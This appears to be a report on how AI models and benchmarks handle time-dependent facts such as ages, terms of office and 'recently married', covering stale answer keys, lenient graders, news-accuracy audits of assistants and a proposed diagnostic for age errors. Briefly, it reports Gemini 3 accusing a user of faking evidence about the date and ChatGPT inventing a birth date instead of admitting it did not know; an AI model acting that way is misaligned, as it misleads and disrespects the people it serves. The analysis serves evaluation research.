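|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

The highest and lowest drift scores conflict with other results in the same paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8 per cent of the time-sensitive questions. This answer differed from the key on 17.1 per cent of the questions and matched it on 60.7 per cent. The key is therefore current for at least 60.7 per cent of the questions and outdated for at most 39.3 per cent.

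The reported drift score for Natural Questions, 24.2 per cent, looks too low. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched only the current answer for 24.1 per cent of the questions and only the key for another 11.0 per cent, so the key and the current answer must differ on at least 35.1 per cent. Inconsistent decisions by the judging model could explain some of the gap. But a copying mistake seems likely, because this score and one other benchmark's drift score are identical, to two decimal places, to Qwen2.5-14B's scores on the same two benchmarks in a different table. The other three drift scores, from 28 to 37 per cent, fit the remaining results much better.

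The method could also overstate how much has changed. In a check of 150 questions, the reported accuracy figures imply that about one in six of those marked time-sensitive were not time-sensitive. In a separate check of 105 search results, about a tenth of the answers were wrong. A wrong search result will usually differ from the answer key, making a correct key look outdated.

Outdated answer keys lower newer models' scores the most. Across all eight models and five benchmarks, the misleading rate ranged from 7.6 to 24.1 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five. It also gave up-to-date answers most often on every benchmark, so it had the most answers that could be marked wrong under an old key. The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller, because most questions are not time-sensitive. Outdated keys lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 4.5 percentage points on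 TruthfulQA and about 0.4 on TriviaQA.

Models also gain marks when their outdated answers match an outdated key, which partly offsets the loss. The alignment gap, which measures the net effect, was positive for about 70 per cent of model-benchmark combinations, so the models' answers usually matched current facts more often than they matched the key. All four Llama models, however, had a negative gap on BoolQ.

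### Outdated passages

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that normally come with a passage. Jiang and colleagues tested the models with and without these passages, which have not changed since 2019.

| Model | Alignment gap without the passage (points) | Alignment gap with the passage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | −14.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 4.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 | −12.2 |
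| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answer more often than with the answer key when it had no passage, but agreed much more often with the key when given one. The passage had this effect on seven of the eight models, all but Llama 2. Some of the models evidently had newer information but answered from the older passage when it was provided.

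BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that repeats an age given in the passage is doing what the test was designed to measure. The same behaviour causes trouble when a search tool finds an old profile and the user wants the person's current age. The model then needs to notice the profile's date and look for the person's birth date instead of copying the age.

### Stored ages and stored birth dates

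An answer key that stores ages would go out of date much faster than any of these five benchmarks. Suppose a researcher writes one on 30 June 2025 and stores "54" for the governor. That answer is right through 13 September 2025 and wrong from then on. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, about 43 per cent of the ages for living people would be wrong by 5 December 2025. All of them would be wrong by 30 June 2026.

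Even regular updates would leave some answers out of date. Meem and colleagues chose a quarterly schedule for facts that mostly change no more than once every six months. If ages were updated on the same schedule, about one in four would be wrong by the end of each quarter, and about one in eight on an average day.

An outdated answer key can also reverse the ranking of two models. On 5 December 2026, a model that calculates the governor's age as of its June 2025 cutoff answers 54, which matches the key. A model that correctly uses the current date answers 56 and is marked wrong. The benchmark would then reward an anchoring error, and a developer who relied on it would choose the worse model for this purpose.

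If the researcher stores "14 September 1970" instead, a program can calculate the right age on the day of each test. It can also calculate time in office from a start date. A stored "3 years" became wrong on 20 March 2026, but a stored start date of 20 March 2022 gives 4 years on 5 December 2026 and will give 5 from 20 March 2027. This only handles changes caused by the passing of time, so somebody still has to add the date if the governor dies or leaves office.

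### A reference date in the prompt

Researchers can instead keep the answer key fixed and tell the model which date to use. If every question about the governor includes the instruction to treat 30 June 2025 as today, the answer "54" stays correct.

In their standard prompt, Madhwal and colleagues instruct the model to interpret words such as "now" and "currently", as well as "age calculations", relative to a date that the researchers fill in, unless the question gives another date. This works well for the answer key because everyone who runs the test has the same correct answers. The study did not compare results with and without the instruction, so it doesn't show how often models follow it.

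A test with a fixed date also no longer shows whether a model assumes the right present when the prompt gives no date. Newer models have to count back to a date before the end of their training data, whereas users need them to count forward. Developers who want to know how an assistant will behave should therefore also run the questions with today's date in the prompt and with no date.

Every prompt that the researchers compare has to include the date. Madhwal and colleagues had models answer each question directly and also work through it in smaller steps. If the two answers differed, the model replied "I don't know". For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, one of the six sets, this method flagged 63 per cent of the wrong direct answers, and 86 per cent of the answers it flagged were wrong.

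However, the prompts printed for the step-by-step methods omit the line about the reference date. A model could therefore give the governor's age as 54 with the direct prompt, which states the date, and as 55 with a step-by-step prompt, where it has to assume one. The difference would look like a gap in its knowledge, even though it used the correct birth date both times. The error is harder to detect if neither prompt contains a date and the model assumes the same outdated one in both, because it then answers 54 twice and the agreement makes the wrong age look reliable.

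### Automatic graders and today's date

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. Its instructions allowed a number to differ from the key by 0.5 or 5 per cent, whichever was larger, but required calendar dates and years to match exactly. The numerical tolerance is sensible for populations or areas but loose for ages. For a key of 56, 5 per cent is 2.8, so every age from 54 to 58 would pass, and for a key of 80, an error of four years would pass. A model with data to June 2025 could give the governor's age as of that month, seventeen months out of date, and still be marked correct.

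Under these rules, a birth year of 1971 instead of 1970 counts as wrong, but the age of 55 calculated from it counts as correct. The rules are stricter for time in office because the numbers are smaller. If the correct answer is 4 years, the allowance is half a year, so an answer of 3 fails. A test of ages should require the exact number, or at least report separately how many answers passed only because of the allowance.

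A grader could also assume an outdated date. This doesn't matter when the answer key is an age, such as 56, because the grader only has to compare two numbers. The judging prompts in Madhwal and colleagues' study and in Jiang and colleagues' study both call for this kind of comparison, and neither gives today's date. But if a researcher followed the advice to store birth dates and passed them straight to the grader, the grader would have to work out the age itself. Given the key "14 September 1970", a grader that assumed it was late 2025 would get 55 and mark the correct answer of 56 wrong.

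Neither study tested its grader on calculating ages. Jiang and colleagues report that theirs was 97 per cent accurate in a comparison with human reviewers, but that comparison checked only whether two answers stated the same fact. The risk that a grader will assume the wrong year is an inference from the experiments in which models without a date in the prompt gave a year close to their training cutoff. A researcher could measure it by giving a grader the birth dates and correct ages of 100 people, once with today's date in the prompt and once without. If the grader rejected more of the correct ages without the date, the likely cause would be that it had assumed the wrong one.

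Old information could also enter earlier, when a model helps to write the key. Wikipedia supplied the answer to only 22.3 per cent of the questions that Jiang and colleagues looked up, and the rest needed a wider web search. Qwen2.5-14B judged whether the results were good enough to end that search. Under its instructions, information did not have to be the most recent, but being outdated "by more than a decade" was a reason to reject it. The instructions did not include today's date. A nine-year-old profile could therefore pass the check and supply a "current" age that was nine years too low, and a model that gave the person's real age would be marked wrong.

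Putting today's date in the grader's prompt would reduce these risks, but for ages it is safer to have a short program calculate the correct number from the stored birth date and the reference date before grading. The grader then only has to compare two numbers.

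## What has been observed in deployed assistants

A deployed assistant is a model with software around it that often adds today's date to the prompt and can search the web. The date and search results should both help the model get ages and terms of office right, so tests of the model alone may not predict what users see. Evidence from real products comes from individual reports by users, reporters and campaigners, and from a few audits in which journalists graded large numbers of news answers. Only the audits can show how common errors are, because each report describes a single case.

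### The EBU and BBC audit

The most detailed evidence is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged each response by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so an answer that later went out of date did not count as wrong.

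The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning a fault that could materially mislead a reader, in 45 per cent of responses. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31 per cent of responses. Accuracy problems affected 20 per cent, but that figure includes misquotations. The table covers only factual accuracy, and the small remainder in each row is responses the journalists could not judge.

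| Assistant | Responses | Significant inaccuracies (%) | Minor inaccuracies (%) | No inaccuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 19.9 | 31.6 | 46.6 |
| Copilot | 675 | 18.4 | 27.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini | 675 | 13.9 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| Perplexity | 681 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 53.7 |

Gemini had the fewest significant inaccuracies here, but 76 per cent of its responses had a significant issue of some kind, mostly because of its sourcing.

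The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems but does not count it separately. The journalists did not count wrong ages or terms of office, so the audit gives no error rate for either. An age one year too low would probably count as a minor inaccuracy, which by definition does not materially mislead. The journalists would also have missed some of these errors, since they reported that checking a single response could take hours.

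The set-up differed from everyday use in two ways. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have steered the assistants towards old articles on its site. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep assistants out, so the assistants could reach more reliable news than usual.

The companies have since replaced the models behind these products, and no international round has yet tested the newer ones in the same way. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication presented in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still uses the 2025 figures and also cites a survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news.

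### Former office-holders in the present tense

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him on 8 May. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope in answers to Finnish or Dutch broadcasters. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

This kind of mistake can make an age wrong by many years. Francis was 88 when he died and would still have been 88 in late May, while Leo was 69. An assistant that took Francis to be pope and gave the pope's age would have been 19 years out, even if it used the correct birth date for Francis and the correct current date, and subtracted correctly.

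The three answers look alike but may have different causes. ChatGPT could have assumed a date before Francis died, or its training data could have ended before then. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the audit, reports that a source ChatGPT cited had the correct information, so its search tool should have helped. Copilot's answer mentioned the death, so it cannot simply have missed the news. The broadcasters saved each answer and its links, but not the hidden instructions or the pages the assistant retrieved but did not cite. Without those, nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right.

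In an answer to the German broadcaster DW, ChatGPT referred to Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as secretary general of NATO. Stoltenberg had left office in October 2024 and Scholz in May 2025. ChatGPT may have assumed a date before October 2024, or it may have used separate pieces of outdated information about the two men. The same two explanations are possible for Gemini's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which named a former justice minister as the current one.

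The BBC found similar errors in an earlier audit of answers from December 2024. ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon as still in office (Research Live, *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*). Sunak had left office as prime minister five months earlier, and Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister in March 2023. ChatGPT also described a Hamas leader as active months after his death (The Decoder, *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*).

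The share of the BBC's responses with significant accuracy issues fell from 31 per cent in the first audit to 25 per cent in the second. These shares are based on only 362 and 237 responses, so chance could explain the fall. The questions and some product versions also changed between the audits.

### A wrong term of office

One of the 30 questions in the later audit was "How long has Putin been president?" Perplexity's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT was 25 years. LRT's evaluator objected that Putin had been prime minister, not president, for four of those years.

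Putin was president from May 2000 to May 2008 and has been again since May 2012. By late May 2025 he had completed 21 years in office, 13 of them since 2012. Including his months as acting president before May 2000 does not change the number of completed years. The answer of 25 fits an unbroken count from 2000 to 2025, so Perplexity probably did not assume an outdated current date. The evaluator suggested that it had taken the number from a source that said Putin had ruled Russia for 25 years. If so, it gave a figure that was reasonable for the source's claim as a wrong answer to a different question.

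The audit's published figures give a rough range for how often answers to the Putin question had significant issues. Leaving sourcing aside, the EBU lists the six questions with the most significant issues, where the lowest rate is 38 per cent, and the six with the fewest, where the highest is 18 per cent. The Putin question is in neither group, so its rate, based on roughly 90 responses, should lie between 18 and 38 per cent. But these issues include missing context and opinions presented as fact, so the share of answers with a wrong number of years could be much lower.

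### Answers that put the present in the wrong year

Some answers in the audit treated past events as still to come. In May 2025, six months after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Gemini and ChatGPT presented his re-election as only a possibility. Gemini's answer cited a White House page that had the correct information. In June 2025, Copilot's answer to a Ukrainian broadcaster gave February as the expected return date for two NASA astronauts who had already returned. An assistant could make these mistakes by assuming an earlier date or by repeating an old article without changing the tense.

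Reports from individual users show the assumed year more directly. In May 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave some users 2024 as the current year. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that Gemini 3 had generated replies denying that it was 2025 and accusing him of faking his evidence. Its replies acknowledged the date after he turned on its search tool, which he had forgotten to do.

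Karpathy's report fits the experiments in which models without a date in the prompt gave a year close to their training cutoff. The AI Overviews case is harder to explain that way because the product is part of a search engine. Neither case shows how often such errors happen or what ages the assistants would have given. An age that is one year too low attracts little attention compared with a chatbot's refusal to accept the year, which people share because it is absurd.

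### The noyb complaint about a birth date

On 29 April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a legal complaint with Austria's data protection authority about ChatGPT's answers to questions about a public figure's birthday. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong information instead of answering that it did not have the date. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was the complainant.

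Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the information. It could block certain prompts, such as those with his name, but only by blocking everything about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it processed about him or where the data came from.

ChatGPT's answers were recall errors, and they were fabricated rather than outdated. noyb's statement gives neither the true date of birth nor the false ones, so it does not show how far off an age calculated from ChatGPT's answers would have been.

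The complaint relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Article 15 gives people access to the data a company holds about them, and Article 16 gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected. noyb's statement concerns accuracy and access, not the duty to keep data up to date, which would matter more for ages than for birth dates. The complaint does not address how that duty applies to an age that a model generates from old text.

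noyb has since brought a second case over ChatGPT, about a false claim that a user had murdered two of his children. It asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning might also correct a birth date, but a model that learned someone's age in this way would be wrong again after the next birthday.

In September 2024 the Austrian authority took the view that it did not have sole jurisdiction over the Schrems complaint, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The noyb case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending around the end of 2025, 19 months after filing.

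### Ages from old articles

Web search gives an assistant access to information about events after its training cutoff, but its answers can still be outdated. In September 2026, a reporter asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions each for the Tom's Guide article *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*. Four of the 15 answers were outdated or incomplete, and three of those came from Claude, which had search turned on. The article identifies the Claude model as version 4.6, which was not Anthropic's newest.

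Claude's answer about Anthropic's own products mentioned Claude Fable 5.1 but still named the older Opus 5 as the newest flagship available to the public. The reporter points out that an assistant has to recognise when it needs to search. The need is easier to recognise in a question about the newest iPhone than in a request to write a governor's biography, which may not seem to depend on the date. None of the five questions was about a person's age or office, and five are too few to give a reliable error rate.

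Search can also introduce errors. Suppose a user asks for a profile of the governor on 5 December 2026, and the search tool finds an article from 30 June 2025 that calls her "the 54-year-old governor". If the assistant copies the phrase, it repeats its source accurately but gets her age wrong, because she is now 56. The number comes from the retrieved page, not from training text as a frozen value does, so a model with newer training data could make the same mistake. A link to the article may make the error more convincing, because a user who follows it will find the same age there.

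The audit's published examples include the same kind of copying, though with facts other than ages. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, citing a 2023 CBC story. The answer matched the story, but NATO had 32 members by the time of the question. In another answer, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to describe a bird flu vaccine trial as under way. An age copied from an article that old would have been about 19 years too low. These cases, and the controlled tests in which models followed outdated passages, make it likely that assistants also copy outdated ages, but they do not show how often this happens.

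Knowing when an article appeared helps an assistant notice that a stated age is out of date, but may not be enough to correct it. Someone who was 54 on 30 June 2025 could be 55 or 56 on 5 December 2026, depending on whether her birthday falls between 1 July and 5 December.

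## "Recently married" and other claims with no fixed time limit

If an old article gives a governor's age and calls her "recently married", both descriptions go out of date. Her age changes on her birthday, but people would disagree about when she stopped being recently married. Suppose the governor in the earlier examples married on 10 May 2025. By 5 December 2026, she has been married for nearly 19 months. Most readers would probably object if a model still called her recently married, but a grader needs a standard for marking the phrase wrong.

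A grader can check some similar terms more fully than others. "Newly appointed" and "new father", like "recently married", depend on a stored date and have no clear point at which they stop applying. "Outgoing" has a clear end, because an outgoing governor becomes a former governor when her successor takes over. "Rising", as in "a rising figure in her party", doesn't refer to a single event, so a grader has no date to count from.

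### What "recently" depends on

"Recently" places an event in the past without specifying how long ago it happened, and the acceptable gap varies with the event. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, compare "John has just smoked a cigarette" with "John has just married". The first suggests minutes, while the second could cover weeks. Their work suggests that the acceptable gap depends on how long an event usually lasts and how often it happens. Adjectives work similarly, since a "young" baby is a few months old and a "young" adult may be 20.

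Some uses of "recently" are relative to another event rather than to the present. *A Corpus-based Study of Temporal Signals* (2012) treats "more recently" as a comparison with an event mentioned earlier. "She entered the state senate in 2014 and, more recently, became governor" will therefore still be true in 2040, and a grader would be wrong to reject it just because it contains the word "recently".

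Even with the event and the date of speaking fixed, there are borderline cases. If the governor is recently married today, it is hard to believe that one more day could change that. But if one day never makes a difference, she will still be recently married on her fiftieth wedding anniversary. This is a version of the *sorites paradox*, in which many harmless steps lead to an absurd conclusion. Philosophers have responded in several ways:

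- On Timothy Williamson's *epistemic theory*, there is a last day on which she counts as recently married, but nobody can know which day it is.
- On Kit Fine's *supervaluationism*, there are many acceptable places to draw the line. The claim is true if it holds for all of them, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither.
- In Lotfi Zadeh's *fuzzy set theory*, the description applies to a degree, such as 0.8 soon after the wedding and 0.1 much later.

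Fernando, in *Temporal propositions as vague predicates*, gives context an important role in avoiding the paradox. He argues against treating the moments that such statements describe as points on a single fixed timeline. Context affects the governor's case too. A columnist listing this month's weddings would leave hers out, while a historian comparing governors over two centuries might call her marriage recent.

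None of these accounts specifies how many days "recently" covers, but they suggest different ways to mark answers. A grader could choose one cut-off and accept that it may be wrong, leave borderline answers unmarked, or give them partial credit.

### Experiments with people and models

Surveys can show roughly where people draw the line. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, used ratings from native English speakers, 100 for each of six events. Participants read how long ago something had happened and rated a sentence about it, such as "Tom had his birthday recently". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and fitted a formula to them:

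fit = exp(−½ × ((Φ(t/s) − m)/d)²)

Here t is the time since the event and s is a spread that depends on the event. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 at t = 0 towards 1. m and d depend on the time word. For "recently" they are 0.45 and 0.09 whatever the event, so only s changes between a wedding and a birthday.

For the governor's wedding, t is 574 days and s is 1,621 days. Φ(0.354) is 0.638, and the fit is exp(−½ × (0.188/0.09)²), or 0.11. The survey covered only seven lengths of time for each event, so the 0.11 comes from the curve rather than from direct ratings. The same formula gives "some time ago" a fit of about 0.76.

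The last column below, calculated from the fitted values, shows how long an event counts as recent if "recently" requires a fit of at least 0.6.

| Event | Spread, s | "Recently" applies for about |
|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Birthday | 219 days | 22 days |
| Vacation | 275 days | 28 days |
| Sabbatical | 555 days | 57 days |
| Year abroad | 862 days | 89 days |
| Marriage | 1,621 days | 167 days |

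These limits are less exact than they look. For marriage, individual ratings differed from the formula by 0.19 on average. Some of that difference exists because people disagree, and no formula with a single curve for each event can remove it.

*TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models from early 2024 on a related task. It gave them the current date and time and lists of 5 to 100 dated household events, then asked questions such as "Did Tom just wash a mug in the kitchen?" The models scored 75 to 92 per cent when the question gave a calendar date, 34 to 74 per cent when it used a phrase such as "yesterday" or "last month", and only 26 to 45 per cent when it used "just", "recently", "some time ago" or "a long time ago".

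The scoring exaggerates the last drop. Groups of 50 native speakers had rated how well each vague word fitted, and the median rating determined the partial credit for a model's answer. If the rating for "a long time ago" was 0.75, "yes" earned 0.75 and "no" earned 0.25, so neither answer could get full marks. The events were also ones such as eating risotto, and the surveys tested "recently" only over the previous two days. The result suggests that models had trouble with vague words even when they had today's date, but it does not show when a model would stop calling someone recently married.

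### How the phrase loses its date

"Recently married" was correct in a June 2025 profile of the governor, and readers could tell from the date at the top of the page when "recently" was. A model may learn the phrase without the date. Software that extracts an article's text for training can leave the date out, and other writers can copy the phrase into undated biographies. News coverage probably makes this worse, because journalists write most about a wedding when it has just happened and would rarely mention later that a governor had been married for 19 months.

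A model can also produce "recently married" from a correct wedding date. If it assumes today is 30 June 2025, the wedding was 51 days ago and "recently" is a reasonable description. Unlike an age, the phrase doesn't show which year the model assumed. An assistant with web search can also copy the phrase from an old page, as it can an outdated age.

Researchers who label time expressions can keep a word and its date together using TimeML, a set of tags for marking up times and events in text. Saurí, Littman and colleagues (2004) describe it in *TimeML Annotation Guidelines, Version 1.1*. *Automatic Rule Generation for Time Expression Normalization* (2021) divides the values in these tags into instants, durations and approximate references. The last group includes PRESENT_REF, for words such as "now" and "currently", and PAST_REF, for words such as "recently".

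Values such as PAST_REF deliberately leave open how long ago something happened. In an example prompt from *Discourse-Aware In-Context Learning for Temporal Expression Normalization* (2024), "the following day" after a mention of 8 May 2014 becomes 2014-05-09, while "previously" becomes PAST_REF. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) similarly tells annotators to leave the number blank when an amount of time is given as "a few" or "several".

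PAST_REF alone would not help anyone who read the governor's profile in December 2026. An older scheme, TIMEX2, adds an anchor, the date from which the expression counts. With an anchor of June 2025, "recently" would still mean shortly before June 2025 even if the sentence were copied elsewhere. Ordinary articles contain no such tag, so copying a sentence preserves the word "recently" but not the date it counts from.

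### Wikipedia's rules on relative time

Wikipedia has the same problem, since editors may not return to a page for years. Its manual of style advises them to avoid words such as "recently", "currently" and "soon" on most pages and to give a date instead. "She married in May 2025" contains more information than "she recently married" and stays true after someone copies it. For facts likely to change, editors can write "as of June 2025". A template, or reusable piece of page code, can produce that phrase and add the page to a list of articles that may need updating.

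Wikipedia has a separate template for ages. An editor enters the birth date, and the software calculates the age when it generates the page. The age shown for the governor would therefore go up after each birthday without an edit. However, a program that saved the finished page on 30 June 2025 would save the age as 54, and a model trained on that copy could learn 54 as a fixed value. A copy of the page's source code would contain the birth date instead of the age.

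A template could not do the same for "recently married" unless someone first decided how long a marriage counts as recent. A benchmark's grader has to decide this too.

### Three ways to grade "recently"

The simplest rule is a fixed window, such as accepting "recently" for anything in the past 12 months. A second rule sets a separate window for each type of event, and a third relies on ratings from a panel of people. The table applies all three to the governor's wedding. The event window is the 167 days calculated above for marriage, and the ratings in the panel column are estimates from the fitted formula.

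| Date of the claim | Days since the wedding | 12-month window | Event window | Estimated panel rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 51 | Accept | Accept | 0.79 |
| 5 December 2025 | 209 | Accept | Reject | 0.53 |
| 5 December 2026 | 574 | Reject | Reject | 0.11 |

All three rules count against "recently married" in December 2026, so this case is fairly clear. They give different results for the claim from December 2025, when the marriage was about seven months old.

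A fixed window for "recently" is easy to apply and gives every grader the same result, but it doesn't account for the type of event. A 12-month window would accept "she recently had her birthday" eleven months after the birthday, when her next one is only a month away. A three-week window would suit birthdays but reject "recently married" for a couple who married a month ago.

Event windows avoid that mistake, and *Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues) shows that software can apply them. The system turns a vague word into a start and end time, such as the previous 140 minutes for "just ate", and searches a database for events between them. Its answers exactly matched the answer key for 85 to 91 per cent of questions. But the researchers generated the key with the same formula, so these scores show that the software applied its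 windows correctly and don't test whether people would agree with them.

The length of an event window also depends on the minimum fit required, which the ratings do not determine. Schmidt and colleagues required a fit of 0.6, the value used for the 167 days above. Requiring only 0.3 would extend the window for marriage to just over a year. The group an event is assigned to can matter even more. Their system puts all daily activities that last minutes into one group, and its spread for that group makes "recently" apply for about 13 hours. The earlier survey gave 1.6 hours for brushing teeth, a short daily activity. Schmidt and colleagues' groups do not cover weddings, appointments or births.

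A panel can judge any event, and partial credit reflects the lack of a sharp limit. But a panel costs more, and the average doesn't show why people gave their ratings. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the panel fully accepted the phrase and half rejected it. A panel's rating of "the governor is recently married" would also go out of date in an answer key, as a stored age does. The surveys avoided this by asking about elapsed time, so the same ratings can apply on any date.

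Panel ratings are also hard to combine. *TRAVELER* calculates the chance that "recently" fits at least one of several events as if the judgements were independent. Suppose five ministers have each married, and each wedding has a rating of 0.2. The formula then gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, for "at least one minister recently married". But someone with a strict standard would probably reject all five weddings for the same reason, so the share of people who accept the statement could be close to 0.2.

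A test of factual accuracy is safest when it scores only the clear cases. A grader could accept "recently married" at 51 days after the wedding, reject it at 574 and leave the claim at 209 days out of the total. This follows the supervaluationist idea that a claim is true or false only when every acceptable limit gives the same result. Some answers go unscored, but the remaining marks depend much less on an arbitrary cut-off.

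### A marriage that has ended

A later event can make the phrase wrong however "recently" is defined. Suppose the governor and her husband divorced in November 2025. On 5 December 2025, 209 days after the wedding, the three rules gave different results on whether it was recent, but "the recently married governor" was false under all of them because she was no longer married. Missing the divorce is a recall error, so giving the model today's date would not correct it.

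"She married recently" could still be true after a quick divorce because it refers only to the wedding, though it would mislead most readers. "She is recently married" also means that she is still married. A grader should therefore check whether the person is still married before applying any rule about recency, and record a missed divorce separately from a dispute about how long "recently" lasts.

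## How a grader can tell the three errors apart

A person has only one correct age in whole years on a given date, so a grader can judge an age right or wrong with more confidence than a phrase like "recently married". Finding out why an age is wrong is harder. The incorrect age of 55 for the governor, for example, could come from an anchoring, arithmetic or recall error. A grader can usually narrow down the cause by asking the model more questions about the same person and by changing the date in the prompt.

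The five questions, the decision table and the date sweep in this section adapt methods that researchers have used for other kinds of fact, but they are untested proposals. The pattern across many people comes from calculation rather than experiment.

### Five questions about one person

| Question | Wording on 5 December 2026 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided age | How old is the governor? | 56 |
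| Birth date | When was the governor born? | 14 September 1970 |
| Today's date | What is today's date? | 5 December 2026 |
| Age with today's date | Today is 5 December 2026. How old is the governor? | 56 |
| Age with both dates | The governor was born on 14 September 1970 and today is 5 December 2026. How old is she? | 56 |

Each question needs a new session. Otherwise, a model that has just written the birth date could use it to answer the next question, which would then test subtraction instead of recall. Madhwal and colleagues took this precaution in one of their step-by-step methods, where the model saw one sub-question at a time and never the full question.

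The grader should also note any date that the software adds to the prompt. If that date is correct, the unaided question no longer shows which date the model would have assumed. Models' answers often change with the wording, so each question should have several wordings. The question about today's date doesn't depend on the person, so it is asked only once per wording, and a test of fifty people with three wordings takes 603 sessions.

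The grader reads the decision table from the top and stops at the first row that fits.

| Pattern of answers | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Age with both dates is wrong | Arithmetic error |
| Birth date is wrong, but age with both dates is right | Recall error |
| Unaided age is wrong, but birth date and age with today's date are right | Anchoring error |
| Birth date and age with both dates are right, but age with today's date is wrong | Failure to combine the parts |

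The arithmetic row comes first because a model that cannot subtract may get every age wrong, even when it has the right dates. The last row doesn't fit neatly into any of the three errors. The model can recall the birth date, has today's date and can subtract, but still gives the wrong age, possibly because it is repeating a frozen value.

### Testing the answer "55"

The table shows how a model would answer the other four questions under five explanations for an unaided answer of 55.

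| Cause of the 55 | Birth date | Today's date | Age with today's date | Age with both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is late 2025 | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2025 | 56 | 56 |
| Counts the 2026 birthday as still to come | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2026 | 55 | 55 |
| Has the birth year a year late | 14 Sept 1971 | 5 Dec 2026 | 55 | 56 |
| Copies the age from a web page of late 2025 | 14 Sept 1970 | 5 Dec 2026 | 55 | 56 |
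| Assumes it is 30 June 2025 and doesn't check the birthday | 14 Sept 1970 | 30 June 2025 | 56 | 56 |

Under the decision table, the last case counts as anchoring alone, although it also contains an arithmetic error. To find that error, the grader can use a program to calculate the age from the two dates the model gave. The governor was 54 on 30 June 2025, so an outdated present does not fully explain an answer of 55. This check doesn't work if the model gives only the year, because she was 54 for part of 2025 and 55 for the rest.

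The grader should ask all five questions even when the model gives the right age unaided, because a wrong birth year and an outdated assumption about the current date can cancel each other out.

The model's answer about today's date is weaker evidence than the age it gives when the prompt includes the date. Prompting experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues showed that a model can state the right year while using verb tenses that fit a different year. They also blocked parts of a model's processing to find which words in the prompt affected the result. Verb tense depended mainly on the year in the sentence, while the words that affected the stated year changed with the phrasing of the question.

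### Several nearby dates

A date sweep repeats the question about the governor's age with a different "today" each time. Dates six months apart are more useful than dates a year apart because they fall on both sides of her birthday.

| How the model gets the age | 5 June 2026 | 5 Dec 2026 | 5 June 2027 | 5 Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dates and calculation | 55 | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| Birth year recalled as 1971 | 54 | 55 | 55 | 56 |
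| Years subtracted without checking the birthday | 56 | 56 | 57 | 57 |
| Birthday always counted as still to come | 55 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Frozen value of 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

A computed age rises by one each year, even if the birth date is wrong. If the model has the wrong birth year but the right day and month, every age is off by the same amount. If the model doesn't check whether the birthday has passed, the age it gives for someone born between June and December goes up between December and June instead.

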